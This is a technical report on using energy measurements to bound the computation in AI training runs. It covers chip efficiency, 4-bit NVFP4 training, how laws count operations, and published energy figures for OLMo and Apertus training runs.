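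A chip can keep the energy spent on fetching numbers low per operation only if it uses each number many times after fetching it. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers, or n operations for each number fetched. When n is 128, fetching adds about 0.6 pJ to each operation. When n is 1,024, it adds only 0.08 pJ, provided the chip has enough memory near its arithmetic units to hold the numbers while it works on them.

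Chips that gain efficiency in this way are less flexible. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025), in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, arrange processors from the most general to the most specialised: ordinary processors, GPUs, chips built around matrix units such as Google's TPUs, and chips made for a single task. More specialised chips move data shorter distances and do more operations per watt. Changing the program takes seconds on an ordinary processor and months on a chip made for a single task.

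### What happens to a limit written in energy

Suppose an agreement limited each training run to 36 GWh because that was enough for 10²⁶ operations on A100s. The same energy would allow 2.9×10²⁶ 16-bit operations on B200s. On Rubin chips using NVFP4 it would allow about 19×10²⁶ at the higher power rating and 25×10²⁶ at the lower one, although a 4-bit operation does less useful work than a 16-bit one.

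The next table shows how many times more operations a fixed amount of energy would support if each trend continued.

| Yearly fall in energy per operation | Basis | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | A100 to B200, 16-bit | 3.8 times | 14 times |
| 29% | Epoch AI, 16-bit | 5.4 times | 29 times |
| 31% | Zheng and colleagues, 16-bit | 6.4 times | 41 times |
| 42% | Zheng and colleagues, lowest precision | 15 times | 232 times |

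The 232-fold figure is unlikely to be reached. The 42% trend adds about one doubling of efficiency every four years to the 31% trend, and this extra gain came from shortening the number formats. Chips have already gone from 16 bits to 4, so few bits are left to remove.

The agreement could instead lower the energy limit every year on a fixed schedule. But if the schedule assumed that the energy used per operation would fall by 31% a year and chips stopped improving, operators who complied could perform only 16% of the intended computation after five years. A limit on the number of operations avoids this problem, but the verifier must know which type of chip is installed, because the conversion to energy is different for each type.

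### When the verifier does not know the chip

If the verifier has inspected the chips and sealed their enclosures, later generations do not affect the bound, because the release of the B200 does not make an A100 more efficient. Better software may get more useful work from an A100, but a correct floor on its energy per operation already accounts for the most efficient way of running it.

Suppose the operator secretly replaces eight A100s with three B200s. At full power, the A100s draw 3,200 W and can perform at most 2.5×10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second. The B200s draw 3,000 W, so the meter shows slightly less power, but they can perform 6.75×10¹⁵ operations per second, 2.7 times as many. The energy bound fails, and so does the capacity bound, because the verifier calculated it from the A100's peak rate.

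A verifier who cannot rule out replacement has to use the floor of the best chip the operator could have. For a company that buys its chips, this might be the best one on the market. A government with its own chip industry could have something better, and the verifier might not know how much better. Only a floor set by the limits of the technology would certainly hold.

### The limits of present chip technology

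Ho and colleagues estimated these limits for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. They gave each quantity in their formula a range, such as 30 to 3,000 transistors switched per operation and a supply voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 V. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the resulting efficiency. The central estimate was 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.0002 pJ/op.

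To compare their limit for 4-bit operations with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the 16-bit limit is 2.9×10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 0.0034 pJ/op. That is 207 times as efficient as the H100, and they give even odds that progress will stop before that point. If energy per operation keeps falling by 31% a year, chips would reach the limit about 14 years after the H100.

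A verifier needs better than even odds that its floor will hold. The estimate has a standard deviation of about a factor of five. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the verifier would have to allow for a gain of about 5,000-fold to be 98% sure.

The estimate also assumes present technology, meaning a digital chip that represents information as electric charge, keeps its memory separate from its logic and contains no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. The chip must also lose the energy stored in its transistors and wires as heat each time they switch, so the estimate excludes reversible computing, which would recover some of that energy.

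Some of the excluded technologies are already on sale. Reuther and colleagues list commercial analog accelerators, mostly for small devices, and an optical accelerator from the company Q.ANT. They also describe d-Matrix's Corsair, a data-centre card that does arithmetic inside its memory. None of these is known to beat the CMOS limit, but the limit does not cover them, so a verifier cannot use it as a floor on their energy per operation.

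Other simplifications make the estimate safer for a verifier. Ho and colleagues considered mainly the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and ignored leakage and the energy used to store data. These omissions can only loosen the bound.

Thermodynamics sets a more basic limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin this is 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4×10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor ln 2.) The number of bits an operation erases depends on the circuit. If a 4-bit operation erased 30 bits, one for each transistor switch in the most efficient case Ho and colleagues consider, it would need at least 8.6×10⁻²⁰ joules, about 1/2,500 of their central estimate for CMOS. Reversible computing could in principle use even less energy, because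 it avoids erasing bits.

A single A100 running at 400 W uses 1.44 million joules in an hour. The table shows the upper bound on how many operations that energy could support under different assumptions about which hardware uses it, ignoring overhead.

| Assumed chip | Energy per operation (pJ) | Operations from 1.44 million joules |
|---|---|---|
| A100, FP16 quotient | 1.28 | 1.1×10¹⁸ |
| B200, FP16 quotient | 0.44 | 3.3×10¹⁸ |
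| Rubin, NVFP4 quotient at 1.8 kW | 0.051 | 2.8×10¹⁹ |
| CMOS limit, 16-bit, central estimate | 0.0034 | 4.2×10²⁰ |
| CMOS limit, 4-bit, central estimate | 0.00021 | 6.8×10²¹ |
| Landauer limit, 30 bits erased | 0.000000086 | 1.7×10²⁵ |

If the Landauer limit is taken as the minimum energy per operation, the energy one A100 uses in an hour could support a sixth of 10²⁶ operations, so the bound would be valid but useless. The CMOS limit is not much more practical, since it allows hundreds or thousands of times more computation than an A100 could perform. Confirming which chips are installed therefore tightens the bound far more than improving the meter would.

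### A chip built for one task

A specialised chip could be much more efficient than the general trend suggests and still be far from these limits. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe their company Exstill's chip designs for running small language models. Each design supports a single model architecture and keeps the model's weights and the state of every conversation on the chip, next to the arithmetic units. Exstill has not yet built the chip, so its energy figures come from detailed simulations of the circuits.

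Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured the energy that NVIDIA's B300, a close relative of the B200, used to generate text, and compared it with the designs. With twelve users, the B300 used 361 millijoules for each token, or short piece of text. The Exstill design would use 0.52 millijoules, about 690 times less. Part of this reduction comes from changing the language model, not just the chip. They also estimate that more careful tuning of the B300's software would roughly halve the advantage.

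The unmodified language model needs 3.6 billion multiply-adds, or 7.2 billion operations, per token. The B300 used 994 millijoules per token when serving one user, which is 138 pJ/op. An Exstill chip made for the same model would use about 3 millijoules per token, or 0.42 pJ/op, which is about 1/330 of the B300's energy. That is still close to the B200's 16-bit quotient and well above Rubin's quotient of 0.10 to 0.13 pJ/op in FP8, the format used in the comparison.

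The B300 did so badly because it did little arithmetic while drawing 461 W. It performed about 3 trillion operations per second, 1% of the A100's FP16 peak. Nearly all the energy went to fetching the model's weights from memory and to the software and control circuits that let a GPU run any program. In the simulations, the arithmetic alone takes 0.246 pJ for each FP8 multiply-add, or 0.123 pJ/op. The Exstill design comes within a factor of 3.4 of that by removing most of the energy spent on anything else.

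A chip like this is therefore a much bigger problem for an estimate of computation than for a bound. If a verifier assumed 138 pJ/op because it had seen a GPU use that much when serving one user, an operator with Exstill chips could do about 330 times as much work as the verifier estimated. A bound with a floor of 0.1 pJ/op would still hold, since the arithmetic alone in the Exstill design uses more than 0.1 pJ/op.

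## Training in 4-bit arithmetic and the question of what counts as an operation

The energy floor depends on the number format as well as the chip, because arithmetic on shorter numbers uses less energy. A verifier could ignore the formats that use the least energy if they were useless for serious AI work, but NVIDIA has trained large language models mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues make a similar argument for ignoring such formats. They consider it "highly likely" that hidden training of a frontier model would run in 16 bits, and they don't regard INT8 training as viable. NVIDIA's earlier 4-bit training weakens this argument and raises the question of whether a 4-bit operation should count the same as a 16-bit one.

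### Why short numbers use less energy

To multiply two n-digit numbers by hand, you multiply every digit of one by every digit of the other and add up the results. A binary multiplier does much the same, so its energy use grows roughly as n². An adder handles each digit only once, so its energy use grows roughly in proportion to n. The energy needed to move a number also grows roughly in proportion to n, because each extra bit takes another wire or memory cell.

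The classic figures come from Mark Horowitz's 2014 lecture *Computing's Energy Problem*. They are for a 45 nm process that was already several years old at the time, so the ratios between them matter more today than the absolute values.

| Operation | Shorter format (pJ) | 32-bit format (pJ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer addition, 8 and 32 bits | 0.03 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Integer multiplication, 8 and 32 bits | 0.2 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
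| Floating-point addition, 16 and 32 bits | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Floating-point multiplication, 16 and 32 bits | 1.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

For integers, the square rule predicts that multiplication takes 16 times as much energy at 32 bits as at 8, which is close to Horowitz's figure. A floating-point number has a significand, which holds its digits, and an exponent, which sets its scale. To multiply two such numbers, a chip multiplies the significands but only adds the exponents. FP16 has 11 significant bits and FP32 has 24, so the square rule predicts that an FP32 multiplication takes 4.8 times as much energy as an FP16 one. The actual ratio is lower, partly because handling exponents and rounding also takes energy.

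Shorter numbers also take less energy to read from memory. In Horowitz's figures, reading 64 bits from a small cache takes about 10 pJ. That read can deliver four 16-bit numbers at 2.5 pJ each or sixteen 4-bit numbers at about 0.6 pJ each.

On a real chip, the saving can be much smaller than the square rule implies. Kimpson and colleagues measured the additional energy an A100 used for extra work, and their lower-limit estimates are 0.76 pJ/op for FP16 and 0.51 pJ/op for INT8, a saving of about a third. They also found that FP16 used about as much energy as BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range but only 8 significant bits. Under the square rule alone, a BF16 multiplication would take about half as much energy as an FP16 one.

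### How FP8 and NVFP4 work

An 8-bit floating-point number has too few bits for both a wide range and good precision. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) explains that FP8 therefore comes in two variants. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three bits for the digits after the leading 1, which suits a model's weights and intermediate results because they need more precision. Gradients, which determine how much training adjusts each weight, need more range, so they suit E5M2, with its five exponent bits and two for the digits.

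The problem is worse with 4 bits, because each number in NVFP4 can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, or their negatives. To cover a useful range, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, which the chip stores in FP8. If the largest number in a block is 12, the scale factor is 2 and the block can represent 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. The chip would store 7.5 as 8 and 0.4 as 0. A second scale factor, in FP32, applies to the whole matrix. The FP8 scale factors add half a bit per number, so NVFP4 uses about 4.5 bits per number.

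The chip multiplies two blocks number by number, adds up the products, applies the two scale factors and adds the result to a running total in FP32. In a peak rate, this counts as 32 operations: 16 multiplications and 16 additions. Applying the scale factors is not counted. Only the multiplications take 4-bit inputs, so half of the counted "4-bit operations" are additions of longer numbers.

According to NVIDIA, its GB200 chips do NVFP4 arithmetic at four times their BF16 rate, and its GB300 chips at six times. If a chip draws the same power in both formats, its energy per operation is lower in NVFP4 by the same factor.

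### Operations the chip skips

Peak figures on data sheets can also include operations that the chip never performs. The A100 and later NVIDIA chips support structured sparsity, in which a developer sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero. The chip skips the multiplications by those zeros and can finish in half the time. NVIDIA still counts the skipped operations, so it lists the A100's FP16 peak as 624 trillion operations per second with sparsity and 312 trillion without.

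Dividing the A100's rated power by the larger peak gives 0.64 pJ/op instead of 1.28, even though no operation uses less energy. A verifier who counts only the operations a chip carries out should use the smaller peak. If skipped operations also counted under an agreement, each operation the chip performed could count as two, and the verifier would have to double the capacity bound and halve the energy floor.

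### NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter test

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once mainly in NVFP4 and once mainly in FP8. At six operations per parameter per token, each run took about 7×10²³ operations. The NVFP4 model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of training, but the gap widened to slightly above 1.5% near the end.

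The two models did about equally well on most tests:

| Accuracy (%) | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual tests | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Common-sense understanding | 77.29 | 76.75 |
| Coding | 59.52 | 56.67 |

NVIDIA suspects that noise in the evaluation explains the coding result. The comparison has no 16-bit model, but NVIDIA also trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit BF16 version. The NVFP4 model's loss was about 1.5% higher. The gap was about 2.5% with MXFP4, a 4-bit format that has larger blocks and coarser scale factors, and MXFP4 needed 36% more training data to match NVFP4's loss.

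Training in NVFP4 required several corrections. One was to round gradients up or down at random, so that 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 otherwise. This keeps the average right, whereas always rounding to the nearest value can introduce a steady bias. Another was to mix neighbouring values in some of the multiplications, so that one unusually large number would not force the rest of its block towards zero. When NVIDIA removed either correction, the loss got worse.

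Training failed when NVIDIA used 4-bit arithmetic for all the linear layers, which do most of a model's matrix multiplication, so the company kept 16% of them in BF16, mostly near the end of the network. The output layer and the core of the attention calculation also stayed at higher precision, and the master copy of the weights was in FP32. A further test suggested that fewer linear layers needed to stay in BF16.

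The layers in BF16 limit how much time the 4-bit format can save. Suppose all the linear layers are the same size and a GB200 runs the NVFP4 ones four times as fast. Compared with using BF16 throughout, the time they take is

0.84 / 4 + 0.16 = 0.37

This makes them 2.7 times as fast, not four times. At constant power, energy use falls by the same factor, so a verifier who assumed every operation used as much energy as a BF16 one would undercount the operations by a factor of 2.7. These figures are estimates from peak rates, because NVIDIA's paper covers training methods, not the run's speed or energy use.

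### Larger runs in 2026

In 2026 NVIDIA used the format for two much larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The operation counts below are six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 test model | 12 billion | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 0.7×10²⁴ |
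| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8×10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6×10²⁴ |

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that training in NVFP4 lost some information. By the end of training, the gradients for 7% of the model's parameters were exactly zero. To find out why, NVIDIA trained a smaller model on 1 trillion tokens in both NVFP4 and BF16, and found about three times as many zero gradients in the NVFP4 run. The number returned to normal when NVIDIA switched that run to BF16. This suggests that 4-bit rounding was turning very small gradients into zeros.

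*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares its main training run, in NVFP4, with copies of the model that were switched to BF16 after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and each trained for another 74 billion. On average, the main run's loss was less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies, a smaller gap than NVIDIA had seen in smaller models. This comparison is only a proxy for a full BF16 run, because a copy already trained on trillions of tokens in NVFP4 may not fully recover from the format's effects. Switching to BF16 also did not fix an instability in the main run, so the 4-bit format was probably not sustaining it.

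*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, reports that an additional correction reduced the loss gap between NVFP4 and BF16 from 0.94% to 0.59%. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares training methods on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

### Can a verifier ignore short formats?

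A verifier can no longer assume that serious training on chips with 4-bit matrix units needs 16-bit arithmetic. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, using about a fifteenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law applies, so it doesn't prove that the format works at that scale. But a verifier needs some reason to expect the format to fail there before ignoring 4-bit operations, and so far the gap in loss between 4-bit and higher-precision training has not grown with model size.

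The argument holds up better for the A100, which has no FP8 or FP4 units. An operator could imitate NVFP4 on its INT8 units, because doubling every NVFP4 value gives a whole number no larger than 12. But the A100's general-purpose units would have to apply the scale factors, and they can perform only 19.5 trillion FP32 operations per second, or 9.75 trillion instructions per second if each instruction does a multiplication and an addition. At two instructions for every 32 operations, the chip could do at most 156 trillion operations per second. That is half its FP16 peak, so the operator would do better to train in FP16.

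Larger blocks would need fewer scale factors. The FP8 model in NVIDIA's test used one for every 128 values in its intermediate results and gradients, and at that size the general-purpose units would no longer slow down the INT8 units. The NVFP4 results don't show whether INT8 training would work well with such large blocks, since INT8 covers a narrower range than FP8. Kimpson and colleagues' view that INT8 training is not viable on an A100 is therefore still plausible, but it is a judgement about current training methods, and new methods could make it wrong without any change to the chip.

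An operator could also hide work other than training a model from scratch, such as running a finished model to serve users or generate training data. Short formats are common for this, and NVIDIA publishes a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4 for such use. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* also found that NVFP4 performed comparably to BF16 for fine-tuning an existing model. A verifier who ignored short formats would miss all of this work.

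### What the laws count

Two laws that set thresholds for training computation count every floating-point operation equally, regardless of how many bits it uses. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", with no minimum number of bits. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, also used the phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

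An NVFP4 operation counts as much as an FP16 one under both the California and EU laws. An INT8 operation counts under the California law but not under the EU law, if read literally, because integers are not floating-point numbers. A developer could not safely rely on this gap, because the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

The format still affects how developers estimate their totals. The Commission's 2025 guidelines allow them to calculate from the model's architecture or from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the running time, the utilisation and the peak rate, which has to be the one for the format used. If a developer trained entirely in NVFP4 on GB200s but entered the BF16 peak with the same utilisation, the result would be a quarter of the true count. A run that mixes formats needs a separate calculation for each.

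It can also be unclear which operations to count when a chip builds long numbers out of short ones. Dongarra and colleagues report preliminary tests in which a B200 emulated 64-bit arithmetic by splitting each number into seven 8-bit pieces. Multiplying every piece of one number by every piece of another takes 49 short multiplications, although a program can skip the least significant ones. The definitions do not settle whether this is one operation or dozens. With this method, the chip solved systems of equations twice as fast as with its own 64-bit units, and its average energy per 64-bit operation fell from 24 pJ to 14 pJ. AI training rarely uses 64-bit arithmetic, but the result matters for setting an energy floor because the circuit designed for a format may not be the one that performs its operations with the least energy.

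### Weighting operations by length

If every operation counts the same, a verifier who doesn't know the number format has to use the format with the lowest energy floor per operation. Suppose an A100 averages 200 W for an hour, using 720,000 joules. With no overhead subtracted, that is enough for 0.95×10¹⁸ FP16 operations at 0.76 pJ each or 1.41×10¹⁸ INT8 operations at 0.51 pJ each. The verifier has to use the higher figure as the upper bound, even if the operator ran only FP16.

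One remedy is to give longer operations more weight. Koopmanschap and Barten mention total processing performance as an alternative to limits in FLOPs. US export controls use this measure to decide which chips need a licence:

total processing performance = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The rules use the peak rate without sparsity. An A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 in FP16 and 624 × 8 = 4,992 in INT8, just above the threshold of 4,800 in the 2023 rules.

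A verifier could apply the same weights to the work a chip has done, so that a 16-bit operation counts as 16 operation-bits and an 8-bit one as 8. On the A100, an FP16 operation then uses 0.76/16, or about 0.048 pJ per operation-bit, and an INT8 operation uses 0.51/8, or about 0.064 pJ, so INT8 no longer adds to the count with less energy than FP16. The 720,000 joules allow at most 15.2×10¹⁸ operation-bits in FP16 and 11.3×10¹⁸ in INT8. The higher figure equals 0.95×10¹⁸ FP16 operations, so the limit is a third lower than before, and the verifier does not need to know which of the two formats the operator used.

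Weighting also makes the bound less sensitive to formats nobody has measured. Kimpson and colleagues did not measure the A100's 4-bit integer mode, which has a peak of 1,248 trillion operations per second, twice the INT8 rate. This mode would lower the floor in an unweighted count if each operation used less than 0.51 pJ, but in a weighted count only if each used less than 0.19 pJ.

This result depends on the chip. On the A100, halving the length of the numbers doubles the peak rate, so all its formats in the table below have the same peak in operation-bits. On NVIDIA's Rubin, shorter formats raise the peak rate by more than that. The last column divides rated power by the weighted peak, using 400 W for the A100 and 1.8 kW for Rubin, the lower of its two reported ratings.

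| Chip and format | Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | Peak × bits | Rated power / weighted peak (pJ per operation-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, FP16 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.080 |
| A100, INT8 | 624 | 4,992 | 0.080 |
| Rubin, FP16 | 4,000 | 64,000 | 0.028 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17,500 | 140,000 | 0.013 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 35,000 | 140,000 | 0.013 |

On Rubin, FP8 and NVFP4 therefore probably use the least energy per counted operation, even after weighting. These figures come from data sheets, so the marginal energy per operation could differ, but an advantage of more than a factor of two is unlikely to disappear entirely. A verifier would have to measure every format on each type of chip before relying on the weights.

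### What a weighted limit gives away

Weighting by length assumes that a 4-bit operation is worth a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. NVIDIA's results suggest that in training it is worth much more. Suppose an agreement limits training to 1.6×10²⁷ operation-bits, which allows 10²⁶ operations in BF16. If a developer uses NVFP4 for 84% of the operations and BF16 for the rest, the average length is

0.84 × 4 + 0.16 × 16 = 5.9 bits

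The developer can then perform 2.7×10²⁶ operations within the same limit.

The NVFP4 model would be slightly worse for the same amount of training, but more training could make up the difference. In NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter comparison, closing a loss gap of about one percentage point took 36% more data. If the same relationship held for NVFP4's 1.5% gap with BF16, closing it would take about 60% more data. The NVFP4 run would then use about 0.6 times as many operation-bits as the BF16 run it matched, so the weighted limit would still allow about 1.7 times as much useful training. This is a rough extrapolation from one small model. If Nemotron 3 Ultra's smaller loss gap is typical of large models, NVFP4's advantage would be greater.

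Giving short formats a higher weight would narrow this loophole but bring back the original problem. On the A100, an INT8 operation uses 0.51/0.76, or 67%, as much energy as an FP16 one. If its weight is above 0.67 of an FP16 operation, INT8 again adds the most to the count per joule. Weighting by length gives it 0.5, which is low enough to prevent this. But if INT8 training ever worked nearly as well as FP16 training, a fair weight would be close to 1. No set of weights can both reflect the usefulness of each operation and remove the energy advantage of short formats, unless usefulness happens to be proportional to energy use.

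Another approach is to disable the short formats. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on a chip's speed or precision. If an A100 could not run formats shorter than FP16, the verifier could use the 0.76 pJ floor without any weighting. But the verifier would have to trust a restriction inside the chip, and a power meter was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. The restriction would also slow down honest developers. On GB200s, the linear layers in a training run like NVIDIA's would take about 2.7 times as long.

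## Training runs whose operation count and energy are both known

A training run can test an energy bound if its developer published both the number of operations and the energy used. The two numbers give the run's average energy per operation. Dividing the total energy by the energy per operation calculated from the chip's data sheet shows roughly how many operations a verifier who could measure only energy would have had to allow for. The data-sheet figure is higher than the chip's true minimum energy per operation, so this estimate is too low and makes the bound look somewhat tighter than it is.

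Few developers publish both the operation count and the energy use of their training runs. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does so for its OLMo language models, and the Swiss AI Initiative published an operation count and an energy estimate for its Apertus model. All these runs either used NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation and 16-bit arithmetic or are similar enough to compare with a run that did.

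### What the developers measured

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, give 1.8×10²³ operations for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 4.6×10²³ for the 13-billion-parameter one, counting six operations per parameter per token. They estimated the energy by recording the power of one server every 25 milliseconds, averaging it over the run and multiplying by the number of servers. This gave 131 MWh for the smaller model and 257 MWh for the larger one. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, explain that the method covers only the GPUs, so the totals leave out CPUs, network equipment and cooling. This suits a comparison with the data-sheet quotient, which also covers only the GPU.

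The smaller model's training therefore used 2.6 pJ/op and the larger model's used 2.0 pJ/op. These figures may be slightly low, because the operation counts include a short final stage of training on selected data and the energy figures may not. Walsh and colleagues describe the energy only as that of "pretraining". If it excludes the final stage, the figures rise to 2.7 and 2.3 pJ/op.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on Ai2's next family of models, gives 5.5 trillion tokens for the main training run of the 32-billion-parameter model, which is about 1.06×10²⁴ operations. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) put the data centre's energy use for that run at 1,423 MWh. They measured the GPUs' power, then multiplied it by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and other losses. Dividing by both factors leaves 681 MWh for the GPUs,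 or 2.3 pJ/op. Morrison and colleagues list the run as 6 trillion tokens, which would give 2.1 pJ/op.

*Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74×10²⁴ operations for the 70-billion-parameter model and estimates that training used about 5 GWh, or 2.7 pJ/op. The estimate assumes that each module, which combines a GPU with a CPU, draws 560 W. At that power, 4,096 modules would use 5 GWh in 90 days, the time the developers think the training would realistically take, including interruptions. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. At 560 W, this is 3.4 GWh, or 1.8 pJ/op. If the modules had drawn their full limit of 660 W for the 90 days, the result would be 3.1 pJ/op. Because the Apertus figure depends heavily on the developers' assumptions, it is weaker evidence than the Ai2 measurements.

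*Deep Ignorance* (2025), which describes training a set of smaller models, gives the H100's dense 16-bit peak as 989 trillion operations per second. This is slightly below the round 10¹⁵ that Ho and colleagues use, so dividing the rated 700 W by the peak gives 0.71 pJ per operation instead of 0.70. The chip's shortest floating-point format, FP8, doubles the peak and halves the energy per operation to 0.35 pJ. The table divides each run's energy by these two values to get upper limits on its operation count, with no overhead subtracted. Operation counts are in units of 10²³, and the number in brackets is the ratio of each limit to the true count.

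| Run | GPU energy (MWh) | Achieved pJ/op | True count | Allowed at 16-bit quotient | Allowed at 8-bit quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 131, measured | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.7 (3.7) | 13 (7.4) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 257, measured | 2.0 | 4.6 | 13 (2.8) | 26 (5.7) |
| Olmo 3 32B | 681, measured | 2.3 | 10.6 | 35 (3.3) | 69 (6.6) |
| Apertus 70B | 5,000, assumed | 2.7 | 67 | 254 (3.8) | 509 (7.5) |

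Even a verifier who knew that the operator had used only 16-bit arithmetic would have to allow for about three or four times as many operations as the run performed. This could matter legally, because the energy alone would not show whether Apertus was above or below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The run stayed below it, but 5 GWh is enough for 2.5×10²⁵ operations at the 16-bit quotient.

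### Where the energy went

The data-sheet quotient assumes that the chip runs at its peak rate while drawing its rated power. A real run differs on both counts, so

achieved energy per operation / data-sheet quotient = (average power / rated power) / utilisation

The Olmo 3 documents give enough detail to trace the steps from the quotient to the achieved figure for the 32-billion-parameter model. Each row of the table changes one thing from the row above it.

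| Assumption | Operations per second per chip (trillions) | Energy per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of 700 W at the peak rate | 989 | 0.71 |
| Average power of 649 W | 989 | 0.66 |
| Reported utilisation of 41% | 405 | 1.60 |
| Only six operations per parameter per token | 376 | 1.72 |
| All chip-hours, including slow periods | 279 | 2.32 |

Low utilisation is the main reason for the gap. The chips drew 93% of their rated power while doing 41% of their peak arithmetic, so most of that power didn't depend on how much arithmetic they completed. Some of it was overhead, which at 100 W per chip, for example, would account for 0.36 of the 2.32 pJ/op. Much of the rest went to moving numbers between memory, the arithmetic units and other chips. The arithmetic probably used very little, since Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.15 pJ for an FP16 operation on an H100.

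GPUs spend some of the lost time waiting, and Walsh and colleagues describe several causes in their own software. A GPU normally takes instructions from a queue filled by the server's processor. If the program needs a result back from the GPU, even just to print it, the queue has to empty before the processor can add more instructions. Another delay came from Python, which occasionally pauses to clear unused data from memory. With thousands of processes pausing at different times, the whole run kept waiting for the slowest one. Ai2 fixed this by making them all pause at the same time.

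The next step in the table comes from how developers count operations. The *Olmo 3* report's utilisation figure implies about 8% more operations per token than the six-per-parameter formula, probably because it includes the core of the attention calculation. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the difference is about 30%. Attention makes up a larger share of the work in a small model, so a verifier comparing energy use across models has to check that the counts include the same operations.

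The last step covers slow periods and interruptions. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours. The run used 1,050,000, or 35% more. The model report mentions crashes and other engineering problems that kept the run below full speed. A later stage of 100 billion tokens took only 3% longer than its speed implied and used 1.8 pJ/op, close to the 1.72 in the table. The energy figure for the main run may be too high if Morrison and colleagues applied the power draw of normal training to hours when the chips were idle.

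The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows a similar loss from restarts. Utilisation falls from 21% to 18% when the slow period after restarts is included. If power stayed the same, this would raise energy per operation by about 17%. The report lists the supply of training data as a separate limit on the speed of the run.

### Published peak rates are not exact limits

A chip may be unable to reach its manufacturer's published peak rate. *Deep Ignorance* cites 794.5 trillion operations per second as the most an H100 can achieve in matrix multiplication, or 80% of its published peak. In training, the H100s averaged 558 trillion each, which is 56% of the published peak and 70% of the achievable peak.

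*LLMQ* (2025), which presents software for training language models on consumer GPUs, reports measured speeds both below and above the chips' published peaks. In a single large matrix multiplication, NVIDIA's L40S reached only about 270 of its advertised 362 trillion operations per second. Two consumer chips, the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5060 Ti, exceeded their published peaks by about 3% and up to 8%, respectively.

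The capacity bound is invalid if it assumes too low a peak rate for the chip, while too high a peak rate only loosens it. If a verifier used the published peak of a chip that could run 8% faster, an operator could do 8% more work than the verifier thought possible. It is therefore safer to measure the fastest rate on the same type of chip, at the highest clock speed the operator could set.

### When a meter adds nothing to a clock

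Olmo 3's main training run used 1,050,000 chip-hours. At the peak 16-bit rate, the capacity bound is 37×10²³ operations. The energy bound is 35×10²³, only 7% lower, when the minimum energy per operation is taken to be the data sheet's power divided by its peak rate. Measured power was 649 W per chip, or 0.66 pJ per operation at the peak rate. If the true minimum is below 0.66 pJ, the energy bound is higher than the capacity bound, and measuring energy does not lower the limit on operations.

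Developers keep their expensive chips busy during large training runs, and a busy chip draws close to its rated power whether or not it is doing much useful arithmetic. An energy reading is therefore less informative for these runs than for work in which chips spend a lot of time waiting.

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts problems and the training rewards its correct answers. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used some chips to generate the answers and others, the trainers, to update the model. Morrison and colleagues found that the trainers were idle about 75% of the time because generating the answers took so long. The trainers drew 130 to 220 W on average.

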